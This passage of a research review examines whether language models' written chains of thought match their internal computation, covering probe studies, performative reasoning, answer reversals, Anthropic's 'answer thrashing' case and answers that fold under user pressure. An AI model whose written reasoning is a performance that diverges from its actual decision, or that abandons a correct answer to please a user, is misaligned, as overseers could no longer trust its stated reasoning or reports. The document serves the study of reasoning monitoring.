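Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that internal commitment to the correct answer matches the written reasoning on only 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. They measure commitment with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, as if the computation ended there. A step counts as internally committed if the logit lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They compare this with whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far, and count a match when both conditions hold or neither does.

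The other 38% of steps don't necessarily show that the model knew the answer early, because the answer can also appear in the text first. Suppose a model solves the library problem correctly, writes "623 + 160 = 783", and goes on to check its first sum. The text has already reached its final answer. But at the end of the next step, the model is about to write some other word, so the lens may give 783 a low probability. That step would count as a mismatch even though nothing is hidden. Li and colleagues found that the answer tended to appear in the text first on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

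They classify 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated", describing them as text that continues after the model has settled on an answer. But their rule requires only a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the answer's probability since the previous step, and that probability doesn't have to be high. About 85% of these steps came from traces in which the lens was not two or more steps ahead of the text, so early commitment can't fully explain them.

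The intervention results are more persuasive. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, and cutting a trace at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting the same trace at a random step. Much of this text does seem dispensable, whether or not "confabulated" is the right word for it. The 61.9% is better understood as the agreement between two rough timing measures than as a rate of honesty.

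### Answers readable before the chain begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. Their probe direction w is the average activation at the last token of the prompt when the model goes on to answer "yes", minus the average when it goes on to answer "no".

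They also tested whether the answer depended on the chain by replacing the chain with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Answer changed, chain removed | Answer changed, misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social acts | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
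| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where the chain of thought generally improved accuracy most. On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the chain began, and the models rarely needed the chain. A misleading chain still changed most answers there, so the chain can change an answer that the activations already encode.

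Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than steering with equal strength in random directions. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a workshop abstract by the same researchers, reports that steering changed the answer over 50% of the time.

Some steered chains contained a false claim that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 steered chains and found 47 of the first kind, 40 of the second, and 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

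Cox and colleagues argue that the invented facts show intact reasoning toward a fixed answer. That is plausible for the 47, but the larger group suggests that steering often just damaged the reasoning. They also steered while the model was writing its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

The result was much weaker in the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. However, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found early decisions in reasoning models on a different task, choosing whether to call a tool. A linear probe could predict the choice, in some cases before the model's first reasoning token. Steering reversed between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought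 often justified the new choice.

### Could the rest be honest checking?

A model that has an answer at step 1 and writes 30 more steps could be checking that answer, just as a person may work through a sum they already know the answer to. The important question is whether the answer would change if the check revealed a mistake.

A flat probe reading can't settle whether a written check is genuine, because a genuine check of a correct answer also leaves the answer unchanged. Selection makes the problem worse. Boppana and colleagues define confident traces as those in which the probe never wavered, so any check that raised serious doubt would have put its trace in the other group. Li and colleagues try to answer the objection by noting that the leading answer never changed during 1,704 confabulated steps, but they had defined those steps by their lack of change, which excluded nearly every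 successful correction.

There is some direct evidence that checks can work. In one MMLU trace, R1's probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe both switched answers. Li and colleagues also added a prompt after the chain to verify each step. This raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on GPQA-Diamond from 10% to 62.5%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a logic benchmark from 87.5% to 65%. Each figure is based on only 40 questions.

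Other checks fail even when they include the relevant information. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose reasoning is often sound and mentions the decisive premise, yet doesn't change the answer the model had already reached.

If the extra text were useful checking, removing it should lower accuracy. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe during training to discourage performative reasoning. On GSM8K, chains became 19% shorter and accuracy rose by 5.2 points. On programming problems, the measured rate of performative reasoning fell from 0.267 to 0.076, but the final model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training. That difference is about four of the 131 problems, so it is unclear whether the probe-based training reduced accuracy.

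Written reasoning can be misleading even when the model is honestly checking its answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one of them had been above 90% since the end of the prompt. Going through the options again may have been worthwhile, but a reader would have thought R1 was still undecided.

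## Are early internal signals overridden later in the chain?

Models sometimes abandon correct answers partway through a chain or give an answer that contradicts their own correct reasoning. But most of the evidence comes from what models answer when researchers interrupt them, and it rarely shows that an internal signal was influencing the output before something overrode it. In the clearest case with internal evidence, the early signal pointed to a wrong answer and prevailed over the correct reasoning that came later.

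### What would show an override

A probe reading that disagrees with the final answer isn't enough to show an override. A convincing case would meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can read an answer or a warning from the activations at one step.
2. Something shows that this signal was shaping the output at that point. For example, the model gives that answer when interrupted, and stops giving it when researchers remove the signal.
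3. The later output goes against the signal, and no new evidence explains the change.

In the library example, a probe that decodes 623 while the model writes 523 meets only the first condition. Suppose instead that the model answers 683, redoes the first sum, finds the dropped carry and changes its answer to 783. This is an ordinary correction because the new calculation explains the change, even though the early answer was shaping the output.

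Bad arguments are harder to classify. Suppose the model reaches the right answer, 783, then wrongly decides that the library was closed on Wednesday and answers 623. Nothing in the problem supports the closure, but a text monitor could detect the error because the model wrote down its reason for changing the answer.

A model could abandon a correct answer, continue past a step that its activations mark as wrong, or return to an early wrong answer after reasoning correctly. The evidence for each of these overrides is quite different.

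### Correct answers that models abandon

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used forced answering to test whether models that end up wrong had the right answer earlier in the chain of thought. They cut each trace at every line break, inserted the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and made the model answer. If any truncated trace gave the right answer but the full trace didn't, they counted the case as harmful overthinking.

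Most of the tests used models that reason about images, but two models received only text. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and questions | Right with no reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some prefix | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
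| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

On GPQA, luck could explain much of the last column. The questions have four options, and Qwen3's average trace had about 125 steps, so the model had about 125 chances to land on the right letter. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their image tests, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which is the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the two formats used different questions. Luck is a less likely explanation for the AIME result, because an answer there can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

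For the image problems, a judge model classified what had gone wrong between the last prefix that gave the right answer and the final answer. Some changes had a visible cause. In one trace, the model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and answered five. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although it wrote that herring would increase. The second case is closer to an override, since nothing in the text supports the switch. The judge classified 21 to 71% of cases as logical errors, depending on the model and benchmark, but that category also includes contradictions and irrelevant detours.

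Stopping traces once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, so some traces would have recovered from a stable wrong answer. The paper also reports that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this seems inconsistent with its definitions. Accuracy and harmful overthinking should add up to the share of questions where at least one prefix gives the right answer. Cutting the same traces short can't raise that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

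Many changes of answer may be noise. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues treat these brief flips as local instability because they don't last long enough to affect the final answer. They count a new answer only if it holds for a set number of consecutive steps. With a minimum of two steps, the sequence C, C, B, C, D, D, D contains one change, from C to D. The smallest model's answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task.

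Caldarella and colleagues set no minimum duration, so they count a trace as harmful overthinking even if the right answer lasted only one step. Models therefore probably abandon answers they had settled on less often than the table suggests.

### Eighty reversals on AIME

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's right answers become wrong when it reasons for longer. They gave a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with reasoning limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If the model tried to stop before the limit, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. They then read a sample of 80 cases in which a right answer at one limit had become wrong at the next.

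In 54 of the 80 cases (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens. It then wrote that it might have overcounted, and by 8,000 tokens it had adjusted the boundary cases and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases (20%), the model tried a different method and made a mistake carrying it out. Zhou and colleagues attributed the remaining 10 (12.5%) to degraded output.

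The paper's totals are less reliable than these readings. It reports that between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 79 answers went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of 60 problems, but the reported accuracy falls by only 0.9 points over that range. The counts therefore can't be what the paper describes, and its claim that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones after about 7,000 tokens needs checking.

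Adding "Wait" may also have caused some of the second-guessing. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline in 312 samples that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced to, but long traces tend to come from harder problems, which would lower their accuracy anyway.

All of this evidence is behavioral. Forced answers and written reversals don't show whether the activations still represented 220 when the model wrote 198. Even in the explicit rejections, the model states a mistaken reason in the text.

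### Can a failed chain still produce the right answer?

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, examined chains of thought that ended in wrong answers. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K problems, once with a chain of thought and once with instructions to give only the answer. They then patched one activation at a time from the chain into the last token of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue, repeating this for every token in the chain and about half the layers.

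Llama got only 8.7% of the problems right when it had to answer directly. With patching, at least one activation from the chain led to the right answer on 99.5% of problems (99.7% for Qwen). These include nearly all the problems where the chain itself had failed (205 of 211 for Llama).

A single success is easy to get, however, because a typical Llama chain allows close to 3,000 patches, so the share of patches that succeed is more informative. In Llama's failed chains, the median share was 8.1%, and a randomly chosen correct chain had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one 82% of the time. Problem difficulty could also explain this difference, since harder problems are harder to solve even after a patch.

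A successful patch doesn't mean that the activation contained the answer. The model was free to keep writing, and it often wrote out a new solution:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Share that reached the right answer |
|---|---|
| A full written solution | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| A shortened solution | 36.6% |
| Just an answer | 10.8% |

Patching in activations from the first quarter of the chain worked best, succeeding 33.6% of the time against 22.0% for the last quarter, even though the model had computed little by then. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about springs that create jellyfish, the original chain multiplied 60 × 60 × 4 and got 144,000 instead of 14,400. Patching in the layer 1 activation from part of the word "jellyfish" led the model to write a correct one-line calculation. An activation that early in the network holds little more than the token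 itself, so the model must have worked through the problem again.

The content of the patch matters. When random vectors of the same length replaced successful patches, only 20.7% still produced the right answer. But random vectors are a weak control. An activation from a chain about a different problem would be a better one, because it would show how much of the effect is a general push towards reasoning in writing.

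*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, gives some evidence against that explanation. For each question, they combined the activations that had recovered the answer and those that had failed into a single direction, then turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along it. This raised Llama's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a chain of thought. The gain disappeared when they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. The useful part of the direction therefore seems specific to each question, although choosing the activations used to build it requires the answer key.

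Linear probes also predicted which activations would recover the answer, with average AUROCs of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Some of this performance may come from distinguishing easy questions, where many patches work, from hard ones.

These experiments do not establish the second condition for an override, because the original chain may not have depended on the states that recovered the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that states leading to wrong outputs came to dominate, which is possible but untested.

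### A probe for the moment of success

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, measured a signal in the original chain at the point where an override would begin. They marked the end of the first correct solution in 61 traces from Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the last 20 tokens before that point from the first 20 after it. The probe was 85.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.928.

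Several controls support the result. A classifier that used only a token's position did no better than chance, and one that used words and word pairs was 63.4% accurate. The most useful control compares correct solutions with incorrect ones, which end with similar phrases. The probe's average score was 0.80 after a correct solution and 0.36 after an incorrect one. A second probe, trained to separate correct from incorrect endings, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on 725 endings. It reached 0.85 in 11 traces that contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one. Problem difficulty can't explain the 0.85, because both attempts in each trace were at the same problem.

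The probe could still be detecting whether the model endorses the solution, as in Lu's experiments. In those 11 traces, the model later replaced the wrong solution, so its activations might already have differed for that reason.

Nobody has yet connected this signal to the reversals that Zhou and colleagues describe. Researchers could track the probe's score through traces that reach a correct solution but end with a wrong answer, which would be more informative than counting reversals again. If the score stayed high while the text moved to another answer, that would be good evidence that the signal was overridden. If the score fell along with the text, the model's internal assessment would have changed too.

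### Do models ignore warnings about errors?

The score from Yuan and colleagues' probe is a prediction made from outside the model, so the confident but wrong traces it flagged don't show that the model ignored a warning. A better experiment would insert a known error into the chain and examine what follows.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with Gemma-2-9B. They took chains that had led to a right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In a correct version of the library problem, they might change 623 to 523. The model could then do one of three things:

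- **Bypass the error.** It writes 623 + 160 = 783 without comment.
- **Correct it.** It writes that the first sum should be 623, and continues from there.
- **Propagate it.** It writes 523 + 160 = 683.

The table covers 21,238 continuations from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy without inserted errors | Bypassed | Corrected | Propagated |
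|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The same kind of numerical change spread in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Errors also spread more often when they came early in the chain. They spread much less often in a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at rates between 2.7% and 16.8%.

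The division between bypassing and correcting isn't reliable. A judge model decided between the two, and changing its instructions raised the share of bypasses among the cases it re-judged from 4% to 89%. The propagation rates are steadier, because a propagated error must produce a wrong final answer. But in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, two human annotators put the rate at 24%, while the automatic labels gave 44%.

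### What the probes around the error detect

Jia and Mu recorded activations at three positions: before, at and after the inserted error. They combined the three vectors, compressed the result to 128 numbers, and trained probes to predict what the model would do. The best probe for propagation was a small neural network, with 86.2% accuracy. The best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.78.

These scores could come largely from recognising the dataset. Bypasses made up 67% of the probes' sample but only 45% of the full data, so the sample must have leaned toward GSM8K. If half of it came from GSM8K and a quarter from each of the other two datasets, always predicting that the error won't spread would be right about 82% of the time at the rates in the table. With that mix, a classifier given only each trace's dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.78, the same as the linear probe's.

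A small test on human labels points to the same problem. The probe for bypassing beat a constant guess by 21 percentage points on MMLU, but it only tied on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard. The choice of labels also matters, since an earlier version of the three-way probe fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when Jia and Mu replaced their keyword-based labels with the judge's.

Steering along a single probe direction changed the type of none of 726 bypassing continuations, and did no better than steering along random directions. Steering along eight directions at the highest strength changed the type of 14 of 57 propagated errors. So although the probes' directions predict the outcome, steering along them has little effect on it, at least with this method.

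Even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't show that a model overrode an internal error signal, because it predicts what the model will do next. A model could follow an inserted error without any internal sign that the step was wrong. To test for such a sign, researchers could train a separate probe to distinguish valid from invalid steps, then apply it at the inserted error. If the probe found a strong error signal when the model went on to follow the error, that would be a first step toward showing that the model had detected the mistake and continued anyway. There is currently no good evidence that this happens in a chain of thought.

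### Computing 24 and writing 48

The strongest internal evidence comes from a failure during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this failure "answer thrashing". The model switches back and forth between two answers, often with signs of distress in the text.

In the published transcript, the model calculates the area of a triangle. It reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It checks the calculation, gets 24, and writes 48 again. At one point it writes "AAGGH. I keep writing 48." After many more reversals, the model correctly derives S = 24 in its final response but then gives the area as 48.

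The correct answer is 24, but the training data had the wrong answer, so the model had received more reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with this kind of labeling mistake.

Two tools linked the model's answer of 48 to activations that were present before it started reasoning. The first, an attribution graph, estimates which features contributed to an output, where a feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can associate with a concept or behavior. The graph linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. The second, an activation oracle, is a model that describes another model's activations in words. Its description of the activations at one token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48."

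This case comes closest to meeting the conditions. Anthropic could read the early signal from the activations, and the attribution graph connects it to the output. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly reaches 24 and never argues for 48. However, the early signal determines the final answer, overriding the correct reasoning that the model writes later. A monitor that relied on early signals would have picked the wrong answer.

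This evidence comes from one transcript, and Anthropic reports no test of whether the model would write 24 with the feature switched off. Repetition may also have played a part, because a language model becomes more likely to write "48" once the trace contains it many times. That can't explain the first 48, but it might explain why the model kept writing it.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar account when Anthropic interviewed it about the behavior. One instance described the model's computation as "being overridden by something external to its reasoning." The interviews add little to the evidence, since Anthropic had shown some of the instances a draft of the system card.

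### How common thrashing is, and what accompanies it

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect thrashing to be common in deployment for either model.

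Mythos Preview also thrashed over things like variable names in code, repeatedly trying to write one name and producing another, so mislabeled answers are not the only cause of thrashing. Anthropic suggests that the model has memorized sequences of text, which then compete with the text its reasoning leads to. If so, thrashing is an extreme form of a more general problem, and milder forms could occur without the model writing any complaint about them.

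Anthropic also measured how strongly the activations pointed in directions associated with different emotions. Averaged over 40 episodes, activation along the directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activation along the directions for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. These curves are unusual in this literature because they follow an internal conflict from start to finish.

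These internal signals may add little to what a monitor can learn from the text. The model writes about its frustration during thrashing episodes, so the activations could partly reflect the words it has just written. The signals also aren't specific to thrashing. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in some thrashing episodes, but also in many long chains without any visible distress. In Mythos Preview, a "desperate" direction rose over 847 attempts to use a broken tool, although there were no competing answers.

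### A correct chain and a wrong answer under pressure

A wrong answer can also come from the user. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to appeals to experts and suggestions of a specific wrong answer, but none contained new evidence. In one example, they asked Qwen3-32B where tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", its chain of thought again concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

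The researchers looked at the first time each initially correct answer became wrong, and had a judge model determine what the chain had concluded at that point. They compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off.

| Questions | Reasoning | Answers that became wrong | Of those, chain still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
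| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the chain and the answer, but the table supports a weaker claim. On the general-knowledge questions, multiplying the last two columns shows that a correct chain accompanied a new wrong answer on 6.1% of questions with reasoning on and 3.9% with it off. This increase is much smaller than the jump from 12.8% to 50.7% suggests. Reasoning mainly prevented cases where both the chain and the answer were wrong, so mismatches made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

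The judge's readings of the chains seem mostly sound. In a check of 100 mismatches, GPT-4o's labels matched the judge's for 86 chains and contradicted them for one. The other 13 were labeled as having no clear conclusion, so some of these chains were less decided than the label "correct" implies. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern as Qwen3, but with only 14 to 17 changed answers per dataset.

The researchers then looked at the output probabilities just before the answer letter. In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most likely next token, and its average probability was 0.82. They argue that something overrides the correct answer at the last moment, probably attention to the letter the user suggested.

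A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that sampling sometimes picks a less likely token. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.82, the model will write something else about 18% of the time, and the researchers looked only at cases where it had. Sampling is unlikely to explain all of the failures, because they were concentrated in rounds where the user proposed a specific wrong letter.

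The study found the mismatch without using probes on activations, because the chain stated its conclusion in the text. A monitor that compared this conclusion with the reply would catch the failure. Rewriting the reply to match the chain was less successful. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of the rewrites made the reply worse and 13% made it better, apparently because the chain discussed the user's wrong option as well as the correct one.

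## Can the internal signal be used to correct the reasoning?

Acting on internal signals has so far corrected only a small share of wrong answers, and it sometimes makes right ones wrong. Steering against a probe's error direction hardly changes accuracy. Some methods that redo a flagged step or steer only the chains that drift have produced small gains. Stopping early when a probe's confidence is high saves tokens but doesn't correct errors. The main obstacle is often repair, because a probe can detect an error without identifying the correction.

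### Removing the error direction

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using their error probe to improve the answers of two Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems. In the first, they steered against the probe's direction while the model wrote. As before, α = 1 removes the activation's component along that direction, and α = 8 reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

| α | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
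|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

The largest gain is 4 points, and the same setting lowered the smaller model's score by 6 points. If the researchers used their usual 200 test problems, 4 points is only eight problems.

The steering may also have removed a somewhat different direction from the one the probe uses. The probe learned its weights on standardized activations, so matching it in the raw activations requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation dimension. The steering formula and the simplified code in the paper omit this step, though the full code may include it.

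### Asking the model to try again

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Accuracy fell from 60% to 57% in one model and from 70% to 67% in the other. These losses come from retrying every problem, although the paper describes the experiment as a test of corrections triggered by the probe. Using the probe to choose between the two attempts left accuracy unchanged.

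Retrying only the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point, even though it couldn't spoil any right answers. In the 3B model, the retry fixed about one wrong answer in 40. A perfect probe would have gained no more than 1 point, so the main limit was the model's ability to correct itself when asked.

### Does a failed patch rule out a causal role?

For the patching test, Yuan and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in some attempts and failed in others. They replaced activations with those from a correct trace, or blended the two. For comparison, they subtracted the error direction on the same problems.

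| Change to the activations | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend with 30% from the correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| Blend with 50% from the correct trace | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction halved (α = 0.5) | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction reversed (α = 2) | 61% | 47% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The 0% is weak evidence for this. Two traces of the same problem can be at different points in different solutions, so an average of their activations may not fit either. A half-and-half blend did more damage than full replacement, which suggests that the mixing itself was harmful. The paper also reports that patching made the output incoherent, and a model that can't write coherently will fail whether or not the error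 signal affects its reasoning.

Subtracting the error direction is a more targeted test. It didn't help the 3B model, but it raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 points, a gain the paper doesn't discuss. The percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the gain is probably two extra right answers and could easily be chance. Together, these tests show that the interventions don't reliably improve accuracy, but the models may still use the error signal.

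### A more thorough search

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, tested whether a better choice of direction or location would help. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle from the TV show *Countdown*, in which players combine six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, a player can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. Some moves lead to dead ends, but the model writes out every move and can go back to an earlier position. A program can check after each move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact.

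Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers then steered the model along three kinds of direction:

- the probe's weights
- the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect reasoning
- a vector optimized directly to make correct final answers more likely

The third kind matters because the direction that best predicts success may not be the one that best produces it. None of the three consistently helped at any component, position or strength they tried. When they steered attention heads on 256 test problems, the optimized vector fixed five answers and broke three. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe's direction fixed three and broke seven. The interventions did change how long the model wrote and how often it backtracked, so they weren't too weak to have an effect.

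So few answers changed that a small benefit is still possible, and a tiny model trained on one puzzle may not behave like a large one. But the result makes it less likely that Yuan and colleagues failed only because they picked the wrong layer or strength.

A simpler reason to expect failure is that a direction for "on the right track" is the same for every puzzle, while the right next move is different each time. Pushing the activations along it adds no information about which two numbers to combine. In the library example, making the activations look more like those of a correct trace wouldn't supply the missing carry. This fits the earlier patching work on direct answers, where directions built for a single question helped a great deal and their average over a task did not. A model could still use a correctness signal, for example to decide when to go back, even if adding that signal never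 improves its next move.

### Steering toward more checking

A fixed direction has a better chance of helping if it controls a behavior that is useful on many problems, such as a model checking its work. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such a direction in four open-weight reasoning models. They inserted an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the slip through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. This also happened when the researchers hid the question during the final answer, so the models weren't always solving the problem again.

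Phan and colleagues computed what they call a critique vector by averaging the activations over the final answer in these recovered runs and subtracting the same average for ordinary correct runs. Adding the vector made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Adding it also improved accuracy when the models had extra time to reason. In one model, the words most closely associated with the vector include "Wait" and "however". The vector seems to encourage the model to object to what it has written rather than supply the correct step.

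The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes than from inserted slips. When no slip was inserted, they reached a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems, including those where the reasoning was right. Among only the traces with a wrong conclusion, the highest recovery rate was about 11%. This is likely because the slips were inserted into problems the models could usually solve, while their own mistakes are concentrated in problems that are hard for them.

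### Tracing the computation behind a step

Another approach is to find the particular computation that went wrong and change only that. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed a method for this called circuit-based reasoning verification. It uses attribution graphs, the tool that linked Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answer to a "say 48" feature. For each step written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it works like this:

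1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP but does its work through 131,072 features, with at most 128 active at a time. Some features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as multiplication.
2. Start from the most likely next tokens at the end of the step and trace their causes backward through the active features to the input. This gives a graph whose nodes are input tokens, features and possible next tokens. The weight of each edge is the strength of one node's influence on another.
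3. Keep only the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence, for example 80%.
4. Summarize the graph in numbers. Some describe its size and the uncertainty of the next token. Others describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they come from. A third group describes the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from input to output.
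5. Feed these numbers to a classifier built from many small decision trees, which predicts whether the step is wrong.

The researchers tested it on true/false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in each trace because it's unclear how to grade a valid calculation that starts from a wrong number. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | True/false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
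|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier trained on true/false | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe trained on the same task | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Best method without training | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The graph classifier clearly beat every alternative on the task it was trained on, but on a new task it did worse than the best untrained method in five of six cases. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that errors in different kinds of reasoning have different internal patterns.

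The linear probe was a weak baseline. It used the average activation over the whole step, and on two of the three tasks its best layer was the embedding layer, which contains only the identity of the tokens. Sun and colleagues got about 85% accuracy from a smaller model by placing their probes at the equals sign, so a better-placed probe might have closed much of the gap.

False alarms would also be a problem. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier has to flag 37% of the right ones. Only 1.2% of these steps were wrong, so in 1,000 steps the classifier would catch 11 of 12 errors and raise about 366 false alarms. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the right steps to catch the same share of errors.

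The most useful result for repair may be in the paper's appendix. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, AUROC stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K and fell to 0.86 on arithmetic. A warning at that point could be used to prevent an error rather than correct it afterward, although some of this early signal may come from how hard the next step is.

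### Two corrected examples

Zhao and colleagues report two repairs. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly got 14 for the inner sum, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. The researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again. The model then added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

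In the second example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model instead multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

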